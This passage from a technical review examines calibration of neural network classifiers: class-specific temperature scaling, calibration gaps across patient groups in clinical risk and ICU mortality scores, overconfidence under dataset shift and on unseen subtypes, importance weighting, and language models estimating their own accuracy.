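*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut ECE on long-tailed CIFAR-10 by 63%, from 9.35% to 3.42%. Calibration error computed separately for each class's probabilities fell by only 17%, from 2.22% to 1.84%.

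A low ECE may also mean that a model has learned very little. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) reports low ECE in a small synthetic test with ten classes for networks whose average accuracy across classes was only about 16%. These networks assigned nearly equal probability to every class.

### Separate temperatures for separate classes

Class-specific temperature scaling fits a separate temperature for each predicted class. Li and colleagues choose each temperature so that, among the held-out cases the network assigns to that class, average confidence equals the fraction correct. This can lower confidence in common classes while raising it in rare ones, which a single temperature cannot do.

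One study tested how well average confidence predicted accuracy on unlabelled images, across 197 kinds of shift in photographs and skin-lesion images. Using a separate temperature for each class reduced the average error only from 7.33 to 7.06 percentage points. Class-specific methods helped more on a test set containing only the two rarest classes of long-tailed CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still large. One likely reason is that a rare case mistaken for a common one gets the common class's temperature instead of its own.

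Fitting a separate temperature for each class also requires held-out examples of every class. If a network is right 80% of the time when it predicts a rare class, five held-out predictions of that class will all be correct about one time in three, leaving none of the errors needed to fit the temperature. Li and colleagues fit a temperature for a class only if the held-out data contain both true examples and predictions of that class.

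When a class has too few examples to fit its own temperature, one suggestion is to share a temperature among classes that the network predicts about equally often. This is a sensible compromise if those classes err in the same direction. A more flexible temperature can make calibration worse. When Chakraborty and colleagues let the temperature vary over ten ranges of confidence instead of linearly, expected calibration error (ECE) on extremely imbalanced data rose from 8.37% to 8.76%.

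### Consequences for the three positions

Calibration on average remains a reasonable aim for a yes/no risk score if the calibration data have the same class proportions as the data in use, or if developers correct for the difference. The correction takes little computation and needs no new labels. But a single temperature is not enough when class proportions change, and a good overall ECE is little evidence of good calibration on a rare diagnosis. Supporters of average calibration should at least report calibration separately for the probability of each dangerous class.

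Those who want calibration within every identifiable group cannot include patients with the rare disease as a group, because nobody can identify them before diagnosis. An alternative is to require the predicted probability of the disease to be calibrated within groups defined by age, hospital or the network's own prediction, but each group will contain even fewer cases of it than the whole dataset.

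Tests that judge a network's decisions directly account for the harm of missing a rare case. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) measures how often networks mistake rare classes for common ones, which it treats as the more dangerous error. But expected harm still depends on the class proportions, and Godau and colleagues found that decision thresholds tuned for one set of proportions did not carry over to another. Conformal prediction has a similar weakness. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) found that standard prediction sets contained the true label more often than the guaranteed rate for common classes and less often for rare ones. A hospital that relies on such a guarantee to avoid missing a rare cancer needs it to hold for that cancer, not just on average across patients.

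## Why calibration differs between groups of people

Hospitals often record patients' age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, so they can check calibration in groups defined by these characteristics. If calibration differs between groups, the right remedy depends on the cause. One group may have more of the types of case that the model gets wrong in every group, or the model may be wrong about that group's patients even when they resemble patients in other groups.

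### A different mix of cases, or a gap between like patients

Suppose a model overestimates risk by 10 percentage points on images from an old scanner and is exactly right on images from a new one. The old scanner took 80% of group A's images and 20% of group B's. The average calibration gap is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points in group A and 0.2 × 10 = 2 points in group B. The groups differ by 6 points, although the model makes the same error for any two patients scanned on the same machine.

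A developer might respond by subtracting each group's average gap from its scores, with these results:

| Calibration gap, in points | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, before | +10 | +10 |
| New scanner, before | 0 | 0 |
| Group average, before | +8 | +2 |
| Old scanner, after | +2 | +8 |
| New scanner, after | −8 | −2 |
| Group average, after | 0 | 0 |

The average error in both groups is now zero, but two patients from different groups with identical images from the same scanner get scores 6 points apart. Subtracting 10 points from every old-scanner score instead would remove the whole error without using patients' group membership.

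Now suppose that the model overestimates risk by 8 points for every patient in group A and by 2 points for every patient in group B, whichever scanner they used. The group averages are the same as before, but correcting for the scanner would not help. The developer has to either find out what separates the groups, such as a missing input or a misleading outcome, or let the correction depend on group.

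A weighted evaluation can distinguish the two situations. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend using one alongside ordinary results by group. In the example, the analyst would count each of group B's old-scanner cases four times and each of its new-scanner cases as a quarter of a case, which gives group B the same mix of scanners as group A. If the scanner causes the difference between the groups, group B's gap rises to 8 points and the difference disappears. Otherwise, group B's gap stays at 2 points.

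Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If group B has 1,000 cases, the 200 from the old scanner carry 80% of the weight, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 308 equally weighted cases. Weighting also works only for differences that someone recorded. If nobody noted which scanner took each image, the two situations look the same.

A gap caused by the mix of cases can still be unfair. Group A's average error is four times group B's, and the hospital should ask why most patients in group A are sent to the older machine.

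### Differences that the inputs miss

Different base rates do not cause miscalibration by themselves. If one group is older and has a higher death rate, a model that uses age can predict higher risks for that group and be calibrated in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible predictions are calibrated in every group if people with the same inputs have the same risk regardless of group. If their risk differs by group, even the best model that ignores group is miscalibrated in at least one group.

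Suppose that among patients with identical inputs, 30% of group A and 10% of group B have the event. If 90% of these patients belong to group B, the best single score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%, which is 2 points too high for group B and 18 points too low for group A. If the groups were the same size, the score would be 20% and each group's error would be 10 points. The smaller group therefore has the larger error, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

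Age is an input that some intensive-care scores omit. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, adds up points for problems in six organ systems. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* compared predicted and observed deaths among patients on life support, using SOFA with and without age. In the validation data, the calibration gaps were as follows:

| Group | Observed mortality | Gap with SOFA alone | Gap with SOFA and age |
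|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.5% | −0.8 points | −0.3 points |
| Black | 12.0% | +1.6 points | +1.4 points |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | +4.3 points | +3.0 points |
| Other | 15.6% | −2.0 points | −3.3 points |

Adding age to the score reduced the gap in three of the four groups here, and in all four in the data used to develop the score. Age explains only part of the problem, since the new score still overestimated Hispanic patients' mortality by a third.

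A developer who cannot find the missing input could add group membership instead, but this is controversial when the group is a race. Critics fear that including race leads to unequal treatment and makes a social category look biological, and some institutions have removed it from their algorithms. Others fear that omitting it makes predictions less accurate, especially for minority groups (*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*). Omitting race from an image network's inputs may not keep it from affecting the predictions. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which networks identified patients' race from X-rays and CT scans with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.99.

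### Small groups in the training data

Training does little to correct a model's errors about a small group, because they add little to the average squared error. Overestimating the risk of everyone in a group by 10 percentage points adds 0.005 to that average if the group makes up half of the cases, but only 0.0001 if it makes up 1%.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turn this into a bound. For squared error,

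average size of the gap in a group ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / group's share of cases)

A model's excess loss is how much its loss exceeds that of the best prediction from the inputs and the group together. If the excess loss is 0.001, the calibration gap can be at most 9 percentage points in a group that makes up half of the cases, but up to 63 points in a group that makes up 1%.

The bound gives the largest error that could go unnoticed; the actual error may be smaller. When Liu and colleagues trained ordinary models on census records and on data about defendants awaiting trial in Florida, the scores were fairly close to calibrated in many groups, even when group membership was not an input. A small group is at greater risk of miscalibration, but its scores may still be well calibrated.

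### Unequal measurement

A model's input can be more reliable for one group than for another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants developed cancer slightly more often than White participants (1.5% vs 1.3%), but fewer reported an affected relative (5.9% vs 8.4%) and more did not know their family history (7.2% vs 4.4%). After adjustment for age, a reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants, but no increase among Black participants.

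A model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history vary with it, improved calibration in both groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, this also raised the share who were Black from 66.1% to 74.4%. Overall AUC barely changed, from 0.606 to 0.613, so someone comparing only AUC could have concluded that race hardly mattered.

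Poor records probably explain only some of this. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants had an affected relative, and this multiplied their risk by 1.8, as it did for White participants. Even if none of them had reported it, the average risk among Black participants with no reported history would be only about 7% higher. Zink and colleagues also point to differences in screening, access to care and environment. Including race in the model corrects for all these causes together, which improves the score but doesn't show which cause matters most.

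*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* also found unequal records. Across the records of 522,105 primary care patients, the availability and detail of family history differed by sex, race and ethnicity, and preferred language.

### Outcomes that mean different things

Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, which may not mean the same thing in every group, partly because treatment can change them. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30% of patients will have a stroke if untreated, and doctors give group A a drug that lowers its rate to 20%. The model then seems to overestimate group A's risk by 10 percentage points. Lowering the scores to match could persuade doctors that these patients do not need the drug. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) therefore compares predictions with an estimate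 of what would have happened without treatment.

The best-known example of a misleading outcome is a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programs, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

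The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if the algorithm scored them above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims and excluded race. It was meant to find patients with high health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict total medical costs.

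The score looked fair when judged against costs, but not when judged against health. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

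Both results were possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to patients' relations with doctors, including discrimination and mistrust. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' illness. An audit that checked the score only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong, however many patients it included.

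To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the outcome:

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
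|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

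The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new version of the model that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The count includes only diagnosed conditions, so it may still understate Black patients' illness if they see doctors less often.

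Recalibrating this score against cost could not have fixed it. Multicalibration would not have helped either, because it would only have made the cost predictions more accurate in every group.

### Mortality scores in intensive care

Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, tested a neural network that predicts death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Its developers had trained it on MIMIC, a public database with about 21,000 eligible stays at a Boston hospital. The researchers tested it on MIMIC and on 6,407 stays at Stanford, then retrained it on Stanford data. For each group, they checked only calibration in the large, which compares average predicted risk with the death rate.

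On MIMIC, the network predicted an average risk of death of 10.4%, but 11.6% of patients died. It was best calibrated for privately insured patients, slightly overestimated risk for those on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), and significantly underestimated it for those on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. It also overestimated risk for Hispanic patients. At Stanford, it predicted an average risk of 7.0%, but 10.2% of patients died. The paper reports that the network still strongly underestimated risk for Medicare patients, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that differences between socioeconomic groups essentially disappeared.

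The network's lack of age data likely explains the Medicare result. The network used 17 physiological measurements but not age, and mortality in MIMIC was 11.1% at ages 50 to 69 and 16.5% at ages 70 to 89. When two patients have similar measurements, the network cannot use age to predict a higher risk for the older one.

After retraining, the network underestimated risk in every group. Calibration in the large was best for Black patients, although the network ranked them by risk far less accurately than it ranked patients in any other ethnic group. Black patients had the lowest death rate of any ethnic group in the test data, 7.3%, so predictions that were too low for everyone may have been closest to the actual rate for them by luck. The whole Stanford dataset had only 354 stays by Black patients, and only a fraction of those were in the test set.

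*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger study of older scores that hospitals already use. It covered about 167,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States, and tested APACHE IVa (142 variables) on data from 208 hospitals and OASIS (ten variables) on MIMIC. The table shows observed deaths divided by predicted deaths, so a value below 1 means the score overestimated mortality.

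| Group | APACHE IVa | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| White | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Black | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Both scores overestimated mortality in every group, probably in part because care had improved since the scores were developed. They overestimated it most for Black and Hispanic patients. At an average predicted mortality of 12%, the APACHE IVa ratios correspond to an overestimate of 4.0 percentage points for Black patients and 2.9 for White patients, so the difference between the groups is much smaller than the error they share. AUC showed no such pattern, and for APACHE IVa it was highest in Hispanic patients.

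The cause is uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues think it unlikely that Black and Hispanic patients received better care. They suggest that some of these patients had abnormal measurements before they fell ill, for example because of chronic kidney disease, so the same reading reflected a smaller acute change. The APACHE IVa difference could also arise if Black patients were more often treated at hospitals where the score overestimated risk for everyone. That cannot explain the OASIS result, which comes from one hospital.

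During the COVID-19 pandemic, guidelines in New York and Michigan used a SOFA score of 12 as a possible cutoff for intensive care. Among patients with scores above 11, Black patients died more than 10% less often than White patients. The score therefore overstated Black patients' risk relative to White patients', and a cutoff meant to identify patients with almost no chance of survival could have excluded Black patients with better chances.

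### Medical images

There is less evidence on image classifiers, and some apparent calibration gaps between groups are artefacts. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize malignant skin lesions in photographs from Brazil. The dataset had about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin. Over 25 runs, the network was about equally accurate for both, but several calibration measures, including ECE, looked worse for dark skin.

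The difference disappeared when the researchers reduced the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one. Small samples raise ECE because confidence and accuracy differ more by chance within each bin, and simulations with known probabilities reproduced this effect. A smaller sample also makes a real difference harder to detect, and the dataset had only about 70 images labelled as dark skin. The study shows that the original comparison was misleading, but it is weak evidence that the network was equally well calibrated for both groups.

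The Brier score can mislead as a measure of calibration because it also depends on how common each outcome is. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present it as a measure of calibration in *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, where they trained a network to tell two types of heart failure apart. The network's Brier score was better for Black patients than for White patients (0.212 against 0.239), for women than for men (0.229 against 0.247), and for patients under 65 than for those aged 65 to 80 (0.218 against 0.247).

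In the full dataset, 66% of Black patients and 58% of White patients had the more common type. The uncertainty term of the Brier score is therefore 0.224 for Black patients and 0.244 for White patients. This difference of 0.020 could account for most of the 0.027 difference between the groups' Brier scores. The network also ranked Black patients more accurately, and the test set included only about 50 of them, so the results do not show which group was better calibrated.

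For skin images, researchers often lack the data to separate the causes. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of magnified skin imaging, found that studies rarely report diagnostic accuracy separately by skin tone. Apparent differences could come from pigmentation, the mix of lesions, their place on the body, how the images were taken, or sampling. A hospital that found a calibration gap for dark skin would need records of all of these to know whether similar patients were getting different scores.

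### Can anyone predict which group will be affected?

The direction of the error is consistent within some tasks but not across them. Intensive-care scores overestimated mortality most for Black and Hispanic patients in both databases that Sarkar and colleagues studied, and SOFA without age also overestimated it for both groups in the triage study. Anyone introducing a new score of this kind should check for that error. But the colorectal cancer model underestimated Black participants' risk, and the care-management score underestimated how ill Black patients were.

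Group size is also a poor guide. Asian patients were the smallest of the four groups in MIMIC, yet OASIS was most accurate for them. Poor accuracy is not a reliable sign of poor calibration either, as the retrained Stanford network showed.

Developers can predict how a model will be miscalibrated for a group better from the likely cause than from the group's name. They can expect a model that omits age to underestimate risk for older patients, and one trained on costs as a measure of need to underestimate the need of people who have trouble getting care. This reasoning often shows whether the model's estimates will be too high or too low, but rarely by how much.

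## Why confidence stays high when inputs change

A network in use receives some inputs unlike any it was trained on, such as scans from a new machine or the first photographs of a species. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure that its confidence falls on such inputs, because log loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples. Its outputs for other inputs depend on how the fitted patterns happen to extend to them.

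### Confidence far from the training data

For one common type of network, confidence can even rise with distance from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input. The proof has three steps:

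1. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there.
2. Within that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have identical weights there, one logit pulls ahead of all the others.
3. Its lead grows without limit, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 100%.

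Suppose two classes have logits of 2α + 1 and α + 3 in the final region. The first exceeds the second by α − 2, so confidence is 95% at α = 5 and 99.97% at α = 10. A temperature of 2 halves the difference and lowers confidence at α = 10 to 98%, but confidence reaches 99.97% again at α = 18. With temperature scaling, confidence therefore still approaches 100% as α grows, but more slowly.

A radial basis function network, by contrast, computes its logits from functions that peak at the training examples. These functions fall to zero with distance, so far from the data every class gets nearly the same probability.

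The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured average confidence on valid images, using a ten-class network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary training with a method that adds noise images to the training set, alters each one to raise the network's confidence, and then penalizes that confidence.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with altered noise |
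|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar classes) | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects and animals) | 76% | 76% |
| Random noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |

The new method brought confidence on noise down to about 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, without making the network less accurate. But it did not change confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the training photographs. Low confidence on noise is therefore weak evidence that a network will have lower confidence on a realistic image of something new.

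Another remedy treats the fitted weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyze networks whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution. They conclude that treating only the last layer this way, which takes little computation, is enough to stop confidence from growing without limit. Their later paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), shows that such networks can still be overconfident far from the data, because the variance of their outputs grows with the square of the distance. The standard deviation therefore grows only as fast as the logits, and confidence can level off at a high value. The extension makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance, which drives the class probabilities towards equality.

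### From the 2019 benchmark to newer networks

Most shifts in practice are much milder than these extremes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways at five strengths and measured ECE for each of the 80 combinations. The methods included ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks, and dropout, which averages repeated runs of one network with random units switched off.

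| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still improved calibration on these images, but ensembles were much better calibrated under the worst distortions. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one. On an ad-click prediction task, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

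Two last-layer methods did no better than the uncorrected network on distorted CIFAR-10 images. These methods used different approximations from those of Kristiadi and colleagues, so the results do not contradict the theory. But they suggest that we can infer little about moderately distorted inputs from a guarantee for very distant ones.

Even ensembles were overconfident on classes absent from training. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. For every method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

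Later studies report more favourable results on distorted photographs. Ovadia and colleagues had found that methods with better calibration on familiar data were usually no better calibrated under shift. Minderer and colleagues instead compared architectures, and found that those best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on familiar images but better calibrated on shifted ones. Hekler and colleagues also found that calibration in newer networks was stable under shift, though partly because the networks were underconfident to begin with, which offset the effect of the shift.

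### New varieties of a known category

A sharp, well-lit image can still show something new. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied unseen subtypes, which are new varieties of a known category. For example, a network that has learned to label aeroplanes and cars as vehicles should also label a ship as a vehicle.

The researchers split the subtypes in each broad category into seen and unseen groups. They trained networks from scratch on only the seen subtypes to predict the broad category, then tested them on new images from both groups. The data came from four families: CIFAR-100, ImageNet, BREEDS (two tasks built from ImageNet classes) and iNaturalist, where the subtypes are species and the categories are biological orders. The researchers used five architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt), but only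 the first two on CIFAR-100. The table shows ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 for the rest, with seen subtypes before the arrow and unseen subtypes after it.

| Dataset | Categories | Subtypes, seen / unseen | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 / 40 | 85 → 45 | 91 → 79 | 6 → 34 |
| ImageNet | 25 | 383 / 3,872 | 91 → 61 | 93 → 82 | 3 → 22 |
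| BREEDS, living things | 17 | 34 / 34 | 89 → 57 | 93 → 84 | 5 → 28 |
| BREEDS, objects | 26 | 52 / 52 | 84 → 45 | 88 → 72 | 4 → 27 |
| iNaturalist | 25 | 3,427 / 3,427 | 76 → 64 | 87 → 83 | 10 → 19 |

Across the architectures, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on the first three families and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. ECE rose by 5 to 28 points, increasing in all 22 combinations of network and dataset. Confidence also became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet, the chance that a correct prediction had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 93% to 78%.

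Overconfidence varied greatly between categories. ResNet-50 was trained on 117 kinds of dog, and its accuracy on new kinds was 96%, with an ECE of 2 points. It was trained on only three kinds of big cat, and its accuracy fell from 96% on those to 5% on new ones, with an ECE of 81 points. Some of that drop may reflect confusion with "cat", which was a separate category, but overconfidence was generally greater in categories with fewer subtypes in the training data.

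In a further experiment that supports a causal link, Su and colleagues kept the number of training images per category fixed and raised the number of subtypes from one to four. The gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points. A developer with a fixed labelling budget may therefore do better to collect images of more subtypes than more images of the same ones.

The researchers tested whether any loss of accuracy has the same effect on confidence by applying 15 kinds of corruption to images of the seen subtypes. They estimated how severe each corruption had to be to lower ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did, and left out corruptions they could not match. Accuracy fell by about 28 points in both cases, but confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on corrupted images and 9.9 points on unseen subtypes. The network was therefore overconfident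 on corrupted images too, but less than on unseen subtypes.

Pretraining nearly removed the contrast between corruption and new subtypes. With a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, confidence fell by 0.52 points for each point of accuracy lost to new subtypes, up from 0.37 without pretraining. For corruption, the figure dropped from 0.76 to 0.56. The contrast is therefore much better established for networks trained from scratch than for the pretrained networks that many developers use. The pretrained network was still overconfident on unseen subtypes, where its ECE rose by 12.8 points, compared with 19.2 without pretraining.

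Recalibration did not solve the problem either. Temperatures fitted to seen subtypes reduced ResNet-50's ECE on unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, but on ImageNet the ECE on unseen subtypes was still 17.8 points, compared with 1.4 on seen ones. A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes lowered their ECE to between 2 and 5 points but raised the ECE on seen subtypes to about 10. An operator could use both temperatures only if they knew which images came from unseen subtypes.

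Standard novelty scores could not reliably identify images of unseen subtypes. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of images of seen subtypes would flag only 12% to 16% of images of unseen ones on ImageNet and BREEDS, and 6% on iNaturalist. A score based on distance from the training data in the network's internal features ranked an unseen subtype as more novel than a seen one 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With the pretrained network, this rose to 75%.

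Requiring calibration within every identifiable group gives little protection when inputs change, because a developer has no labelled examples of a kind of input that has not yet appeared.

### What held up under real shifts

Artificial corruptions and held-out subtypes may not represent the changes that hospitals and other users face. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. Four tasks used medical images: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different places, and tissue slides with different staining. The others covered wildlife cameras in new locations, new subtypes of objects and animals, and a change from photographs to other kinds of image.

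No training loss was consistently better than ordinary log loss once the models had been recalibrated. Without recalibration, the best choice was label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% with a slightly lower one, combined with a penalty on very confident predictions. This combination was more consistent than either technique alone. It gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and halved the ECE on two of them.

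For single models, the most effective change to recalibration was adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the cases used for fitting. About one photograph was added for every ten cases. The added photographs improved calibration under shift, even for medical images. Temperature scaling fitted with the textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data.

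Raising the temperature to suit shifted images also lowers confidence on familiar ones, where it can make the model underconfident. On five of the eight tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar images, probably in large part for this reason. A hospital that expects few changes might reasonably prefer to keep the better calibration on familiar images.

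Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch when inputs differed from the training data, whichever correction the researchers used. In a separate test, the improvement was attributed to pretraining, not model size. Minderer and colleagues saw little benefit from extra pretraining data, but they measured it on images similar to those used in training.

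Ensembles of three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. If two models give the first of two classes 90% and the third model gives it 10%, their average is 63%, so disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. When all three agree, averaging leaves confidence unchanged. Calibrating each model before averaging worked better under shift, while calibrating the average worked better on familiar images. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough. The best results overall came from ensembles of pretrained models, each corrected with ordinary temperature scaling. Running several models on every case may be too slow or expensive for some systems.

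### Correcting with labels from another setting

Importance weighting uses labelled cases from one setting to estimate how a model will perform in another. Each labelled case with input x gets the weight

w(x) = frequency of x in the new setting / frequency of x in the labelled data

If the weights are correct, the weighted average loss over the labelled cases equals the expected loss in the new setting. A developer can then fit a temperature or Platt scaling by minimizing the weighted loss.

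Suppose 90% of a car company's labelled images show daytime and 10% show night, but its cars will drive equally often in both. To match driving conditions, daytime images get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and night images a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the network is calibrated by day and overconfident by 20 points at night, its average calibration gap is 2 points in the labelled data. The weighted average is 0.1 × 5 × 20 = 10 points, which is what the average gap would be on the road.

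The method depends on three assumptions:

- **The same input has the same outcome probabilities in both settings.** If night images from another country show unfamiliar road signs that look like familiar ones, the old labels give the wrong answer.
- **Every kind of input in the new setting also occurs in the labelled data.** No weight can make up for a complete absence of night images, or of an unseen subtype.
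- **The developer can estimate the weights.** A common way is to train a second classifier to tell the two settings apart and convert its probabilities into weights.

Changed class proportions need a different correction, because they usually alter the outcome probabilities for a given input.

Any method that lacks labels from the new setting must rely on some assumption. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with two possible settings that have identical inputs. The outcome occurs in 25% of cases in one setting and 75% in the other. A method that uses only unlabelled data must give the same score in both, so its score will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

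### Language models on unfamiliar topics

Developers can also train a language model to estimate its own chance of answering correctly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to make this estimate before answering multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. On topics held out from training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73.

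That large improvement conceals two different signals. The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability a model gives to the correct option. They defined consistency by how strongly its probability is concentrated on a few options, whether right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities / log of the number of options)

If a model assigns 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence score that rises with consistency will be high for this kind of mistake.

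On held-out arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On held-out medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its medical confidence never fell below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing among four options, although its accuracy was near zero on many questions. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also switched to following consistency. Across all the datasets, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training questions.

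Yax and colleagues argue that a firmly held false belief may look the same inside a model as a true one, so consistency is the best signal on unfamiliar topics. Their results fit this argument, but high correlation does not establish calibration, and the models were small and answered without reasoning first. Larger models that reason before answering might detect more of their own errors.

Afrin and Shihab tested whether corrections carry over between tasks when language models act as judges, estimating the probability that another model's answer is correct. They used 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarization. The table shows the main comparison, which covers 448 transfers between tasks for eight of the judges. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

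| Correction | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Importance-weighted Platt scaling | Old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | Old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All tasks except the new one | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 cases from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

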